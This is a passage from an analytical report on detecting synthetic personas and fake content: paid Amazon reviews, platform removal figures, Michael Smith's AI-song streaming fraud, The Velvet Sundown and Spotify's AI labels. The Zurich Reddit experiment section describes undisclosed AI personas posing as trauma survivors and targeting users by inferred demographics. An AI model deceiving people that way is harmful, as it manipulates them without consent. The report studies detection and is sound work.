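Payout records are the best evidence for linking accounts, but they identify only the person who receives the money. A real person with a valid tax form can still sell under an invented photographer's name, and the form does not show whether that person took the pictures.

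### What a library would have to publish

A fair comparison of these signals would start with a random sample of all contributors, not just accounts already reported. The marketplace would check whether each contributor was a real person or business and had made or owned the work it sold, then publish how many synthetic and genuine contributors each signal flagged. If 1% of contributors were synthetic, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100, enough to estimate the share a signal catches to within about ten percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would include only about ten, which is too few.

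The checks would have to use evidence other than the signal under test, or the results would be circular, as they may have been with Yelp's filter. Investigators who don't know how each signal scored the contributors could interview them and ask for originals.

The library would also have to report results separately for labelled AI images, unlabelled AI images and human-made work, because an account can be genuine in all three cases. An audit of random unlabelled images would show how reliable the labels are. Figures on account closures, with reasons and successful appeals, would show how often enforcement harms genuine contributors. Repeating the audit after a rule change, such as new upload limits, would show whether operators had adapted by opening more accounts.

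## Review platforms' records and the market for fake reviews

Review platforms publish more about their enforcement than stock libraries do, and economists have observed the trade in fake reviews directly. In much of this trade, sellers pay real customers for praise instead of using synthetic personas, so tests for invented people or machine-written text can miss all of these reviews.

### How the refund trade works

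In private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, a member buys a seller's product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal. Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), published in *Marketing Science* in 2022, is the most detailed account of this market. It covers the same roughly 1,500 products on which the researchers tested their reviewer-network detector. From late March to October 2020, they also counted the Facebook groups. On an average day they found about 23, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

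In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers estimated that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used these groups in a year. That figure is probably too high. It looks more like a count of requests than of sellers, since 568 requests a day in each of 23 groups comes to about 4.8 million requests a year.

About 15% of the products came with a commission, averaging $6.24, on top of the refund. For the rest, the main cost was the product. Suppose an item sells for $20, costs $6 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $5 of the price. An ordinary sale earns the seller $9. Refunding the $20 turns that profit into an $11 loss, so 50 reviews cost $550.

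### What paid reviews did for sellers

The same three researchers reported in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that after a seller began recruiting reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The higher ratings lasted two to four weeks, while the gains in sales rank and search position lasted longer.

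Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so these changes alone don't prove that the reviews worked. In March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little benefit from them, so these sellers served as a control group. Compared with this group, fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

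The evidence mostly contradicts the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could work like advertising by helping good new products get noticed. In the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars. The end of the paid five-star reviews would explain part of the drop, but the share of one-star reviews also rose above its level before recruiting began, which suggests that many buyers felt misled.

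Amazon deleted about half of all reviews on these products, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already made their extra sales.

### Verified purchase as an economic signal

A verified purchase resembles the costly signals in Spence's theory. A genuine customer has already bought the product and pays nothing extra for the verification, while an operator with 1,000 invented customers must make 1,000 purchases to verify them all.

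The refund trade weakens this signal because the seller gets back part of the money it pays out. In the example above, the seller pays out $20 but receives $15 from Amazon, so the review costs it only Amazon's $5 and the $6 product. A competitor who wanted to post a verified one-star review of the same item would pay the full $20 and get only the item. Verification is therefore a better defence against attacks by rivals than against self-promotion.

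Sellers in the Facebook groups also wanted reviewers who lived in the United States and had reviewed products before. The resulting reviews come from real accounts with ordinary histories, so account age and past activity do little to identify them either. The remaining evidence comes from connections between accounts, later events, and records outside Amazon.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Who can see it | Main weakness |
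|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | Several sellers drawing on the same group of people | Amazon; outsiders in part | Small hobbies also have overlapping customers |
| Timing | A jump in reviews and ratings that fades within weeks | Anyone | A sale or a request for feedback looks similar |
| Later ratings | One-star reviews from disappointed buyers | Anyone | It arrives after the extra sales |
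| Later deletions | Products that lost an unusual number of reviews | Amazon; outsiders who kept copies | Amazon took over three months on average |
| Refunds | Payments from a seller to customers who returned nothing | PayPal | PayPal does not see the reviews |
| Recruiting posts | The product, and when the campaign began | Facebook; anyone in the group | New groups replace deleted ones |

The refund is the strongest proof that a review was bought, but it happens outside Amazon. Amazon has records of the purchase and the review, PayPal has a record of the payment, and Facebook has the request. The recruiting post on Facebook is often explicit, but the other records look fairly innocent on their own.

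### Paid people and polished text

Review platforms usually want to know whether a reviewer actually used the product, which a content classifier does not measure.

| Who wrote the review | Content classifier | Verified purchase label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, own words | Passes | Yes |
| Honest customer, polished with AI | May flag it | Yes |
| Refunded customer, own words | Passes | Yes |
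| Refunded customer, AI text | May flag it | Yes |
| Invented customer, AI text, no purchase | May flag it | No |

Becky Foley, head of trust and safety at the travel review site Tripadvisor, said that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want more polished prose, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. Tripadvisor removes them anyway because it does not want "a sea of sameness".

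Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, had a language model produce versions of Tripadvisor hotel reviews, including some that imitated travellers using AI to refine their own text. The AI versions differed systematically from the human reviews. The paper also cites an earlier finding that AI-paraphrased hotel reviews resembled one another more than they resembled their originals. Honest guests who use the same chatbot could therefore look coordinated, as could users of the same personal agent.

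Tripadvisor's policy is defensible as a rule about style, but the number of reviews it removes as AI-generated does not show how many were deceptive. A platform that wants to catch deception and keep honest customers would need to treat an AI flag as a reason to check that the stay or purchase happened.

### What the platforms report

Trustpilot (2026), a site for reviewing businesses, announced in November that it had removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. The table combines its figures, reported by NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) and TechInformed, with Tripadvisor's (2025). The number of reviews submitted to Trustpilot in 2024 is calculated from the other two figures.

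| Platform and year | Reviews submitted | Removed as fake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2024 | about 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | about 8% |

Trustpilot says automated systems caught more than 90% of the fakes it removed in 2025. Tripadvisor's software rejected 7.3% of submissions and sent another 4.9% to human moderators, according to Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel*. Some of those rejections may have been for rule violations other than fakery, so the figures do not show what share of fakes the software caught.

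Both companies emphasize behavior when they describe their methods. Foley said that Tripadvisor relies less and less on a review's text and more on how it was posted. Its system looks for sudden spikes in submissions, attempts to hide an internet address, and patterns in how users interact with their devices. In 2024, Trustpilot introduced software that looks for evidence that a review was bought. Tripadvisor's investigators also pose as review brokers. When a recruit posts a first paid review for them, they use the data attached to it to find that person's earlier ones.

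Only a small part of Tripadvisor's problem involves AI text. It removed 214,000 reviews as AI-generated in 2024, or 0.7% of submissions. It linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses reward their staff for positive reviews. Foley described employees asking a parent or friend to write a review that mentions the employee by name.

"Boosting", in which a business or its staff promote themselves, made up 54% of the fraud that Tripadvisor detected, and Tripadvisor classified another 39% as member fraud. NBC DFW puts paid reviews at 4.8%, but PhocusWire gives 4.8% for malicious reviews and 2.1% for paid ones. PhocusWire is probably right, since its figures bring the total to about 100%.

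*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes an outside analysis of 2.7 million reviews, in which 1.95% of new ones disappeared within seven days. Reviews that named a member of staff disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others, even though Google had introduced a rule about them in April. The 1.95% is not an estimate of how many reviews are fake, because it leaves out reviews that Google blocked before publication or removed after a week, and it may include reviews that reviewers deleted themselves.

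### What removal counts leave out

A platform can count only the fakes it finds. Trustpilot's "more than 90%" is the share of removed fakes that software caught, which is easily mistaken for the share of all fakes that Trustpilot catches. If every removal was correct, Trustpilot's 2025 figures are consistent with very different amounts of remaining fraud:

| If Trustpilot caught | Fakes still on the site | Share of published reviews |
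|---|---|---|
| 90% of all fakes | 0.9 million | 1.4% |
| 75% | 2.6 million | 4.2% |
| 50% | 7.8 million | 12.5% |

Some fake reviews get through. Which?, a British consumer organisation, bought reviews from a broker for a fake business, and they appeared on Google despite its automated checks. The broker's claim that "millions of businesses" buy reviews for Trustpilot is a sales pitch and not evidence of scale. Planting fake reviews like this is the right way to measure the share that a platform misses, and a platform could do it with thousands of reviews.

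A rising number of removals is also hard to interpret. Tripadvisor removed 1.2 million fake reviews in 2022, 2 million in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024. Foley attributed the increase to better detection, more submissions and a stricter policy on incentives. But PhocusWire reports that Tripadvisor said fake review attempts were 34% lower than the year before. Removals and attempts evidently measure different things, and neither shows how many fakes readers see.

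The counts give little information about mistaken removals. Tripadvisor members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the company kept 72% of them after checking. These were reviews that somebody wanted removed, so the figures do not show how many honest reviewers had their reviews removed.

### Trustpilot reviews after new AI models

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use without classifying individual reviews. They reasoned that if people use AI to write fake reviews, a better or cheaper model should change the reviews that appear soon after its release. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model.

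Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or experience, and about 60% of the reviews were verified. The researchers assumed that unverified reviews were much more likely to involve AI. They used difference-in-differences, as Goldberg and Lam did for stock images. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after, and subtracted the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones.

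Unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, with their average rating falling by 0.017 stars, the share with one star rising by 0.34 percentage points, and the share with five stars falling by 0.46 points. The change came from dates when only a new model was released, while price cuts made no clear difference. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the change was strongest for those with the fewest and the most.

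Lerman and colleagues think that some businesses used AI to attack competitors. They suggest that it is riskier for a business to praise itself, because the platform can easily see who benefits. They also found a short-lived increase in days when a company received 20 to 99 reviews of the same type. The increase peaked about three days after the event and may indicate organised campaigns.

The attack theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. New models also reached ordinary ChatGPT users, whereas the price cuts applied to developers who pay to use OpenAI's programming interface. Some of the extra one-star reviews could be genuine complaints that a better chatbot made easier to write. That would explain why one-star reviews rose after model releases but not after price cuts, though it would not explain the bursts. Lerman and colleagues also consider whether Trustpilot's filtering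 changed at the same time, which they think is less likely but cannot rule out.

The effect is also small. The sample contains roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from the weeks after the ten dates, and 0.34% of those is about 1,900 extra one-star reviews. This conversion is rough because the study weights each company's day equally, regardless of how many reviews it received. By comparison, Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because it captures only short-term changes in reviews that survived Trustpilot's filter.

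The refund trade is another problem for this design. He and colleagues warn that comparing verified with unverified reviews does not work where paid reviewers actually buy the product. If some of Trustpilot's verified reviews, which serve as the control group, were also fake, the comparison could miss part of the effect.

The researchers also measured how similar a company's reviews were to each other. They expected AI text to be more uniform but found no significant change in similarity, although ratings and timing shifted slightly. Bursts of reviews are usually legitimate. On days when a company received at least 100 reviews of one type, 85% of the reviews were verified, compared with 60% overall. This is probably because companies ask many customers for feedback at once.

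Verified reviews are not a neutral sample of opinion. Even before the new models, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified ones for the same company. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer anonymity and that businesses may invite mainly satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Showing only verified reviews would keep out many invented customers but also hide many real complaints.

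### Readers who suspect an AI author

Reviews can also be evidence about who made a product. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and its scores agreed closely with Dibia's own on 50 reviews.

Only 38 reviews (4.4%) expressed clear suspicion. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, where it came from 13 reviews of three titles, and below 6% in each of the seven other categories. Dibia then tested whether three facts about a book predicted suspicion:

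| Fact about the book | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of publisher | Average suspicion score of 1.80 for 15 self-published books and 1.15 for 52 from established publishers (p = 0.002) |
| Share of five-star reviews with a verified purchase | No significant correlation (0.155, p = 0.20) |
| Length of five-star reviews | No significant correlation (0.086, p = 0.48) |

The two null results are weak evidence that review behavior is irrelevant. With 71 books, a correlation has to be about 0.23 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest one. Neither measurement has much to do with authorship, since people who buy and enjoy an AI-written book also leave verified five-star reviews.

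Publisher type is more informative because an established publisher normally deals with the author and edits the book. It is still only a proxy for whether the author is real, and most self-published authors are. A rule based on publisher type would mainly burden newcomers.

The study measures readers' suspicion of AI use, which is often wrong. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of using AI. Seven of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify offered no evidence. Readers who found a book shallow were about three times as likely to blame AI if the book was about AI (13.0%) as if it was non-technical (4.4%).

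Other accusations were more specific. For example, reviewers of one gardening guide wrote that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. At least two reviewers expressed suspicion about each of eight books, and for four of these they also cited concrete evidence, such as an untraceable author or AI-generated pictures. Dibia suggests that platforms look for this combination of several suspicious reviewers and concrete evidence, and ignore isolated accusations. The combination would be a useful reason to investigate, but a platform would have to check that the reviewers were independent, because a rival could buy accusations.

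Star ratings did not reflect suspicions of AI authorship. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 ratings and reviews, although half of the 18 critical reviews in the sample accused it of being written by AI.

### Laws against fake reviews

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the deception in fake reviews rather than the tools used to write them. As early as 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller that had bought Amazon reviews. Its rule on reviews took effect in October 2024. The rule bans six practices and allows penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026).

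Two of the six bans cover most of the cases in this section. One prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist, never used the product or misrepresent their experience. It applies to both AI-generated reviewers and human ghostwriters. The other prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, as the refund trade does, even if the customer exists and likes the product. An honest customer who uses AI to polish a review violates neither ban.

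In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and hidden incentives for reviews since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, whereas the FTC's rule mainly targets those who create, buy or sell them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Under older consumer law, the CMA obtained commitments from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to act against businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews.

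If each of the 50 reviews in the earlier example counted as a separate violation, the maximum US penalty would be about $2.7 million, while the seller spent $550 on the reviews. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of the full penalty would cost the seller about $2,650 on average. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they have to find out who is behind a seller's account and collect the money, which is difficult if the seller is abroad. Payment records help identify the seller in a way that a review's text cannot, because a refund connects a particular seller to a particular review.

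## Exposed operations and what gave them away

In a few cases, a guilty plea or confession has settled whether a persona was synthetic, so the answer doesn't depend on a detector. For three of them, enough is public to work out who noticed, what gave the persona away, and how long it took.

### Michael Smith's artists and listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina who also owned medical clinics, collected streaming royalties from 2017 to 2024 on songs that bots played. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Most of what follows comes from the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), which quotes many of Smith's emails. The indictment put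 the royalties at more than $10 million, and Smith claimed $12 million in an email of February 2024.

The scheme needed fake listeners and fake artists. Smith and his helpers registered the listener accounts under made-up names, and at some points had as many as 10,000. He paid for the accounts with debit cards issued to nonexistent employees and hid that they were all running from his home. The fake artists, with names such as Calm Baseball, Callous Post and Camel Edible, were credited with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs that Smith got from the head of an AI music company.

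In October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the accounts could earn:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per day | 1,040 accounts × 636 songs each | 661,440 |
| Royalties per day | 661,440 × half a cent | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties per month | $3,307.20 × 30 | $99,216 |
| Royalties per year | $3,307.20 × 365 | $1,207,128 |

Each account would bring in about $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription. The estimate was realistic, since Smith told his partners in June 2019 that the plays were earning about $110,000 a month. At half a cent per play, that is 22 million plays a month, or about 730,000 a day.

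An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Nobody listens like that, so the accounts' listening patterns were a strong signal from the beginning, though the streaming patterns of individual songs were easier to disguise.

### Why Smith needed so many songs

Smith's emails explain the problem he was trying to solve. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. With 661,440 plays a day to distribute, the size of the catalogue decides how conspicuous each song is:

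| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66,144 |
| 1,000 | 661 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

He first played songs from a publicist's catalogue and then tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In October 2018, he began playing AI-generated ones. Under a contract dated February 2019, the AI company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue they earned, whichever was greater. That June he asked for another 10,000 so that he could spread the plays more thinly.

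The AI songs were therefore an adaptation to behavioral detection. They hardly had to convince anyone as music, because software was streaming them. In March 2019 the supplier told Smith that they were making "instant music" rather than music. Better generators may still have helped. According to the indictment, improving quality made detection less likely, but the indictment includes no example of anyone becoming suspicious because of how a song sounded.

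A content classifier would not have exposed the early part of the scheme, when the bots were playing human-made songs. It could have flagged the AI-generated songs used later, but Deezer did not introduce its classifier until January 2025, four months after the charges against Smith became public. Even then, flagging the songs would not have shown whether anyone was faking the plays, which was the crime.

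Spreading the plays made individual songs less conspicuous but did not reduce the total. In April 2023 alone, Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music, about nine times as many plays as Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received there that month, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). At 636 songs a day per account, that takes about 4,200 accounts running without a break. Anyone who had added up the plays by payee, instead of by song or artist, would have found an unknown musician getting far more plays than Swift.

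### Who raised the alarm about Smith

Companies that handled Smith's music became suspicious years before the prosecution. The indictment describes four occasions:

| Date | Who acted | What they told Smith or did | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor | One of his songs fitted a pattern usually linked to fake plays | He had no intention of committing fraud |
| October 2018 | The same distributor | Several services had reported abuse, and it planned to withdraw all his releases | The accusation was "absolutely wrong and crazy" |
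| March 2019 | A streaming service, through another distributor | It believed he had faked plays | He demanded proof and mentioned promotion companies he had hired |
| March–April 2023 | The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a US nonprofit that pays songwriters their streaming royalties | It stopped his payments and confronted him | His representatives denied the fake plays and said a human had written every song |

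Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud* quotes a statement in which the MLC claims credit for identifying the fraud early. The MLC did stop its payments well over a year before the indictment, but a distributor had given the first recorded warning five years before the payments stopped, and the October 2018 warning rested on reports from the streaming services. There may have been an even earlier warning, since Longreads' *A Billion Streams and No Fans* (2025) mentions a jazz album that Smith released with Jonathan Hay in 2017, which did well until somebody flagged it for fraud.

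These warnings all concerned plays. The MLC apparently also asked about output, since Smith's representatives explained to it how he could write and record so quickly. The MLC was well placed to notice how much he produced because, although the invented artists had thousands of names, a songwriter has to claim songs to be paid for them, and Smith's representatives described him as the author.

The scheme lasted seven years partly because each company could act only on the music it handled. After one distributor planned to withdraw Smith's releases, he worked with others, and in March 2023 he promised a Florida distributor that he would not fake any plays.

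An honest musician whose promoter had secretly used bots would have made the same denials as Smith, who complained in 2019 that the service had withheld money without showing any evidence. A streaming service has no good way of telling such a musician from a fraudster by a single album's plays. Prosecutors had the emails in which Smith gave the instructions, and records showing that $1.3 million of the royalties, about a sixth of the sum he later forfeited, had gone into the debit cards that paid for the bots.

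On 6 October 2026, eight and a half years after the distributor's first warning, Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). The Music Fights Fraud Alliance had told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". Smith's conviction is the first of its kind in the United States, although Denmark had already convicted a streaming fraudster.

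### The Velvet Sundown

It took about a month to expose The Velvet Sundown, an invented band. As far as anyone has established, its operators did not need to invent listeners. But with a single band that had a million monthly listeners, they could not hide among thousands of other artists, and some of those listeners looked the band up.

The evidence came out roughly in this order:

| Evidence | What it supported | What else could explain it |
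|---|---|---|
| No trace of the four members: no concerts, interviews or personal accounts | The members might not exist | The band was new |
| Band photographs that looked computer-generated | Somebody had made the pictures with AI | Real musicians use AI for publicity pictures too |
| Deezer's label on the albums | The recordings were AI-made | Real musicians release AI-made recordings |
| A statement on the band's own Spotify profile | The whole project was synthetic | Hardly anything |

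The first evidence was the band's missing history, which was stronger evidence here than it would be for most new artists. A real band with a million listeners normally has former bandmates, venues it has played and relatives who boast about it. Missing corroboration therefore becomes stronger evidence as the audience grows, and an operator cannot avoid this while building a large audience.

The band's biography included a line of praise credited to Billboard, but nobody could find it in the magazine, which further weakened the band's credibility.

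Deezer's classifier may have been the first to identify the music as AI-generated, since Deezer was already scanning uploads and could have flagged the albums before any listener complained. But Deezer had begun showing AI labels to its users only that June, and the band's audience was mostly on Spotify, which had no such label. When Deezer said publicly that its tool had identified the music as entirely AI-generated, it confirmed what people already suspected and made it much harder to defend the band as merely obscure.

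The first confession came from an impostor. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon ran an X account in the band's name and angrily denied that it used AI. He then told Rolling Stone that he was the band's spokesman and that it had used Suno, but soon admitted that he had no connection with it. Journalists had accepted him because he controlled a plausible account. The later statement was reliable because it appeared on the profile that released the music, which only the operators or their distributor could edit.

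The project continued after the admission. The operators had broken no obvious law, the band kept its profile, and Spotify only later introduced a label for such personas.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, to measure how persuasive a language model could be. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a point called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and neither its users nor its moderators knew about the experiment.

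The personas posted more than 1,700 comments. Some personas claimed personal experience that made an argument more persuasive, posing for instance as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

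The researchers reported that no user had suggested the comments came from AI. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had finished. On 26 April the moderators told users, naming 13 accounts and explaining that Reddit had already removed others. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts.

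Readers noticed nothing in four months, but Reddit caught some of the personas without a tip-off. It did not explain which signals it had used. It may have recognised AI text, or it may simply have removed new accounts that behaved like spam, without discovering the experiment. The experiment continued with the remaining accounts.

Most parts of the behavioral footprint were of little use here. More than 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day, and even if the 13 named accounts had written all of them, each would have averaged only about one a day. There were no sales or payouts, and the personas did not all promote one candidate or product, since each argued against whatever the other person had said. Off-platform corroboration did not help on a forum where nearly everybody is anonymous. Few readers would ask someone who says they have survived rape to prove it, and a forum that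 required proof would silence real survivors.

Content was a more promising signal, because arguments on r/changemyview tend to be several paragraphs long and moderators could have averaged a classifier's scores over each account's comments. But the researchers checked comments by hand before posting them, so they were unlikely to leave a giveaway like the refusal messages that exposed the fox8 botnet.

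The experiment caused an outcry, mainly over consent. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the paper, so the persuasion result never went through peer review. That result is also weaker because other bots may have been among the posters and the "human" commenters. The finding that nobody complained does not depend on the persuasion figures, but it does rely on the researchers' own reading of the replies.

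### What the three cases have in common

| | Michael Smith | The Velvet Sundown | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was fake | Listeners, and the artists they played | A band and its history | Commenters and their life stories |
| Who noticed first | Distributors and streaming services | Listeners, and possibly Deezer | Reddit, for some accounts; no readers |
| Signal | Patterns in the plays | No trace of the members | Not published |
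| What a content classifier contributed | Nothing on record | Confirmation | Unknown |
| Time from start to first suspicion | About a year | A few weeks | Unknown |
| Time from start to full exposure | About seven years | About a month | About four months |
| What settled it | Emails and bank records | The operators' statement | The researchers' disclosure |

No detector settled any of the three cases. Signals raised suspicion, sometimes very early, but proof came from the operators' own words. The speed of exposure also depended little on the amount of deception. Smith invented thousands of people, yet his scheme lasted seven years because no listener had any reason to care about Calm Baseball. The Velvet Sundown invented only four, but it was exposed sooner because it attracted the attention of a million people who could check.

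The cases are a biased sample, however, because only operations that failed or confessed become known. Suppose investigators expose 80 of 100 careless operations and 10 of 100 careful ones. Nearly nine in ten known operations would then be careless, although only half of all operations are. A detector that performs well on the known cases could still miss most careful operations.

The time to exposure has a similar bias. Any operation that began in January 2025 and was exposed by December 2026 lasted less than two years, while those that will last longer are still undetected. The average for recent exposed cases is therefore too short. Smith's seven years may be closer to what a moderately careful operator can expect, but it is only the longest of three.

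The signals that appear in exposed cases also depend on who was looking. A fraud prosecution requires a financial loss, so court cases contain many economic signals. Listeners can see photographs and biographies but not payout records, so the cases they expose rely on photographs and biographies. Neither group is likely to find a campaign whose operator pays no one through the platform and attracts no curious audience. A count of the signals that gave away known personas would therefore mostly measure how many investigators had access to each kind of evidence.

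Confessions also skew the record of exposed operations. The Velvet Sundown's operators could profit from the publicity, and the Zurich researchers had planned to disclose what they had done. A seller of fake reviews or a government with a network of invented voters has no such reason to come forward.

The Zurich experiment is still the least biased of the three as a test of detection, because its personas are known whether or not anyone caught them. Reddit could compare the accounts it removed with the researchers' full list and work out what share it had found. This is impossible for streaming fraud, where there is no full list of others doing what Smith did. A platform could learn the same thing by planting harmless personas of its own, such as musicians with no listeners, much as Which? did with fake reviews on Google.

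## Checking a persona against the world outside the platform

Listeners exposed The Velvet Sundown by searching for its members outside Spotify and finding no trace of them. In 2026 Spotify began making similar checks itself and displaying the results as badges on artists' profiles. The badges illustrate what off-platform corroboration can establish and how a scammer can evade it by using a real musician's identity.

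### Verified by Spotify

On 30 April, Spotify introduced a green check mark with the words "Verified by Spotify" for artists who meet three criteria:

- Listeners have actively sought out the artist over a sustained period, not just during one spike.
- The artist and the music comply with Spotify's rules.
- There are signs of a real artist on and off the platform, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts.

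Spotify applies these criteria and also has people review profiles. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists cannot qualify, but Spotify will verify artists who use AI tools if they present themselves authentically. The badge therefore describes the artist, not the recording, although CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* told readers that it indicates whether a person or AI created a song.

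Concerts are much harder to fake than social media accounts or a merchandise shop, which an operator can open in an afternoon. Sustained listening is expensive to fake, but Michael Smith's bots supplied steady plays for years. The badge's reliability therefore depends on how reviewers weigh the evidence, which Spotify did not explain in its announcement.

Spotify also said that the badge would cover more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for, or hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent. But Spotify has millions of artist profiles, so most have no badge. Spotify gives low priority to "functional" music, which people play in the background, and to content farms.

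### The AI Persona badge

Spotify identifies real artists with Verified by Spotify and invented ones with the AI Persona badge, which it announced on 11 August and began showing in mid-September. It applies the term "AI Persona" to any artist whose profile shows a realistic-looking person created by AI. The relevant evidence is the artist's name and pictures, including album covers that depict the artist. Artists can separately declare how they used AI in a recording through a feature called AI credits.

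The process has several steps:

1. Operators can declare an AI Persona in Spotify for Artists, the dashboard where artists manage their profiles. The profile then carries the badge "AI Persona".
2. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those above a certain audience size, which it has not specified. If its reviewers conclude that the identity is AI-generated, they apply the badge "Likely AI Persona" and notify the artist.
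3. The artist can confirm the badge, appeal, or do nothing, in which case the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision.
4. If the artist later changes the name, picture or biography, Spotify may review the profile again.

In both versions, the main consequence is that Spotify leaves the artist out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations. According to Fortune (2026), the exception is for listeners who opt in to such songs, for instance by following the artist. A labelled artist's catalogue stays on the service, according to PPC Land, but listeners have to find the artist before Spotify can recommend it.

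Spotify's rule would have hurt The Velvet Sundown. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the band's songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The rule would keep a labelled band out of Discover Weekly, but not out of playlists that other users make. It would not have stopped Smith, because his bots played whatever he told them to. Most of his thousands of artists would probably also have been too small for Spotify to review.

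Operators who depend on recommendations have little reason to declare themselves. An undeclared persona keeps its recommendations until Spotify finds it. The operator can then confirm the badge, and the profile shows the same "AI Persona" label as one that volunteered, with no penalty for waiting under the published rules. Spotify could penalise late disclosure, but that would also make mistaken labels more harmful to real artists.

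The badge covers only some synthetic personas. Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026) explains that it does not apply to stage names or to characters that do not look photorealistic. A ghost artist with an invented name and a picture of a landscape therefore falls outside the definition. The badge could also be given to a real person, such as a songwriter who sings every note herself but hides behind an AI-generated portrait of someone else.

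Stereogum reports that Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles by 20 October. Hypebot quotes Spotify's claim to be the only major streaming service that labels AI-generated artist identities, whereas Deezer and Tidal label recordings. Spotify's published totals do not separate operators who volunteered from those its reviewers identified, and include no figures on appeals.

### Fake songs on real artists' pages

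On 10 September 2026, a new single called "Riding High" appeared on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band that had nothing to do with it. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) explains that he made the song with a simple prompt to Udio, an AI music generator, to show how easily scammers can do the same. It also reached the band's pages on Apple Music, Amazon Music and Tidal. Tidal had by then stopped paying royalties on recordings it recognised as wholly AI-made, so a scammer might have earned nothing there, but the song still appeared under the band's name.

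Maiberg's experiment repeated what had already happened to many musicians. According to SpaceDaily, the British folk singer Emily Portman found an album called "Orca" under her name, with song titles like ones she might have written. eWeek reports that a song appeared in 2025 among the recordings of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989, with a computer-generated picture of a blond stranger on the cover.

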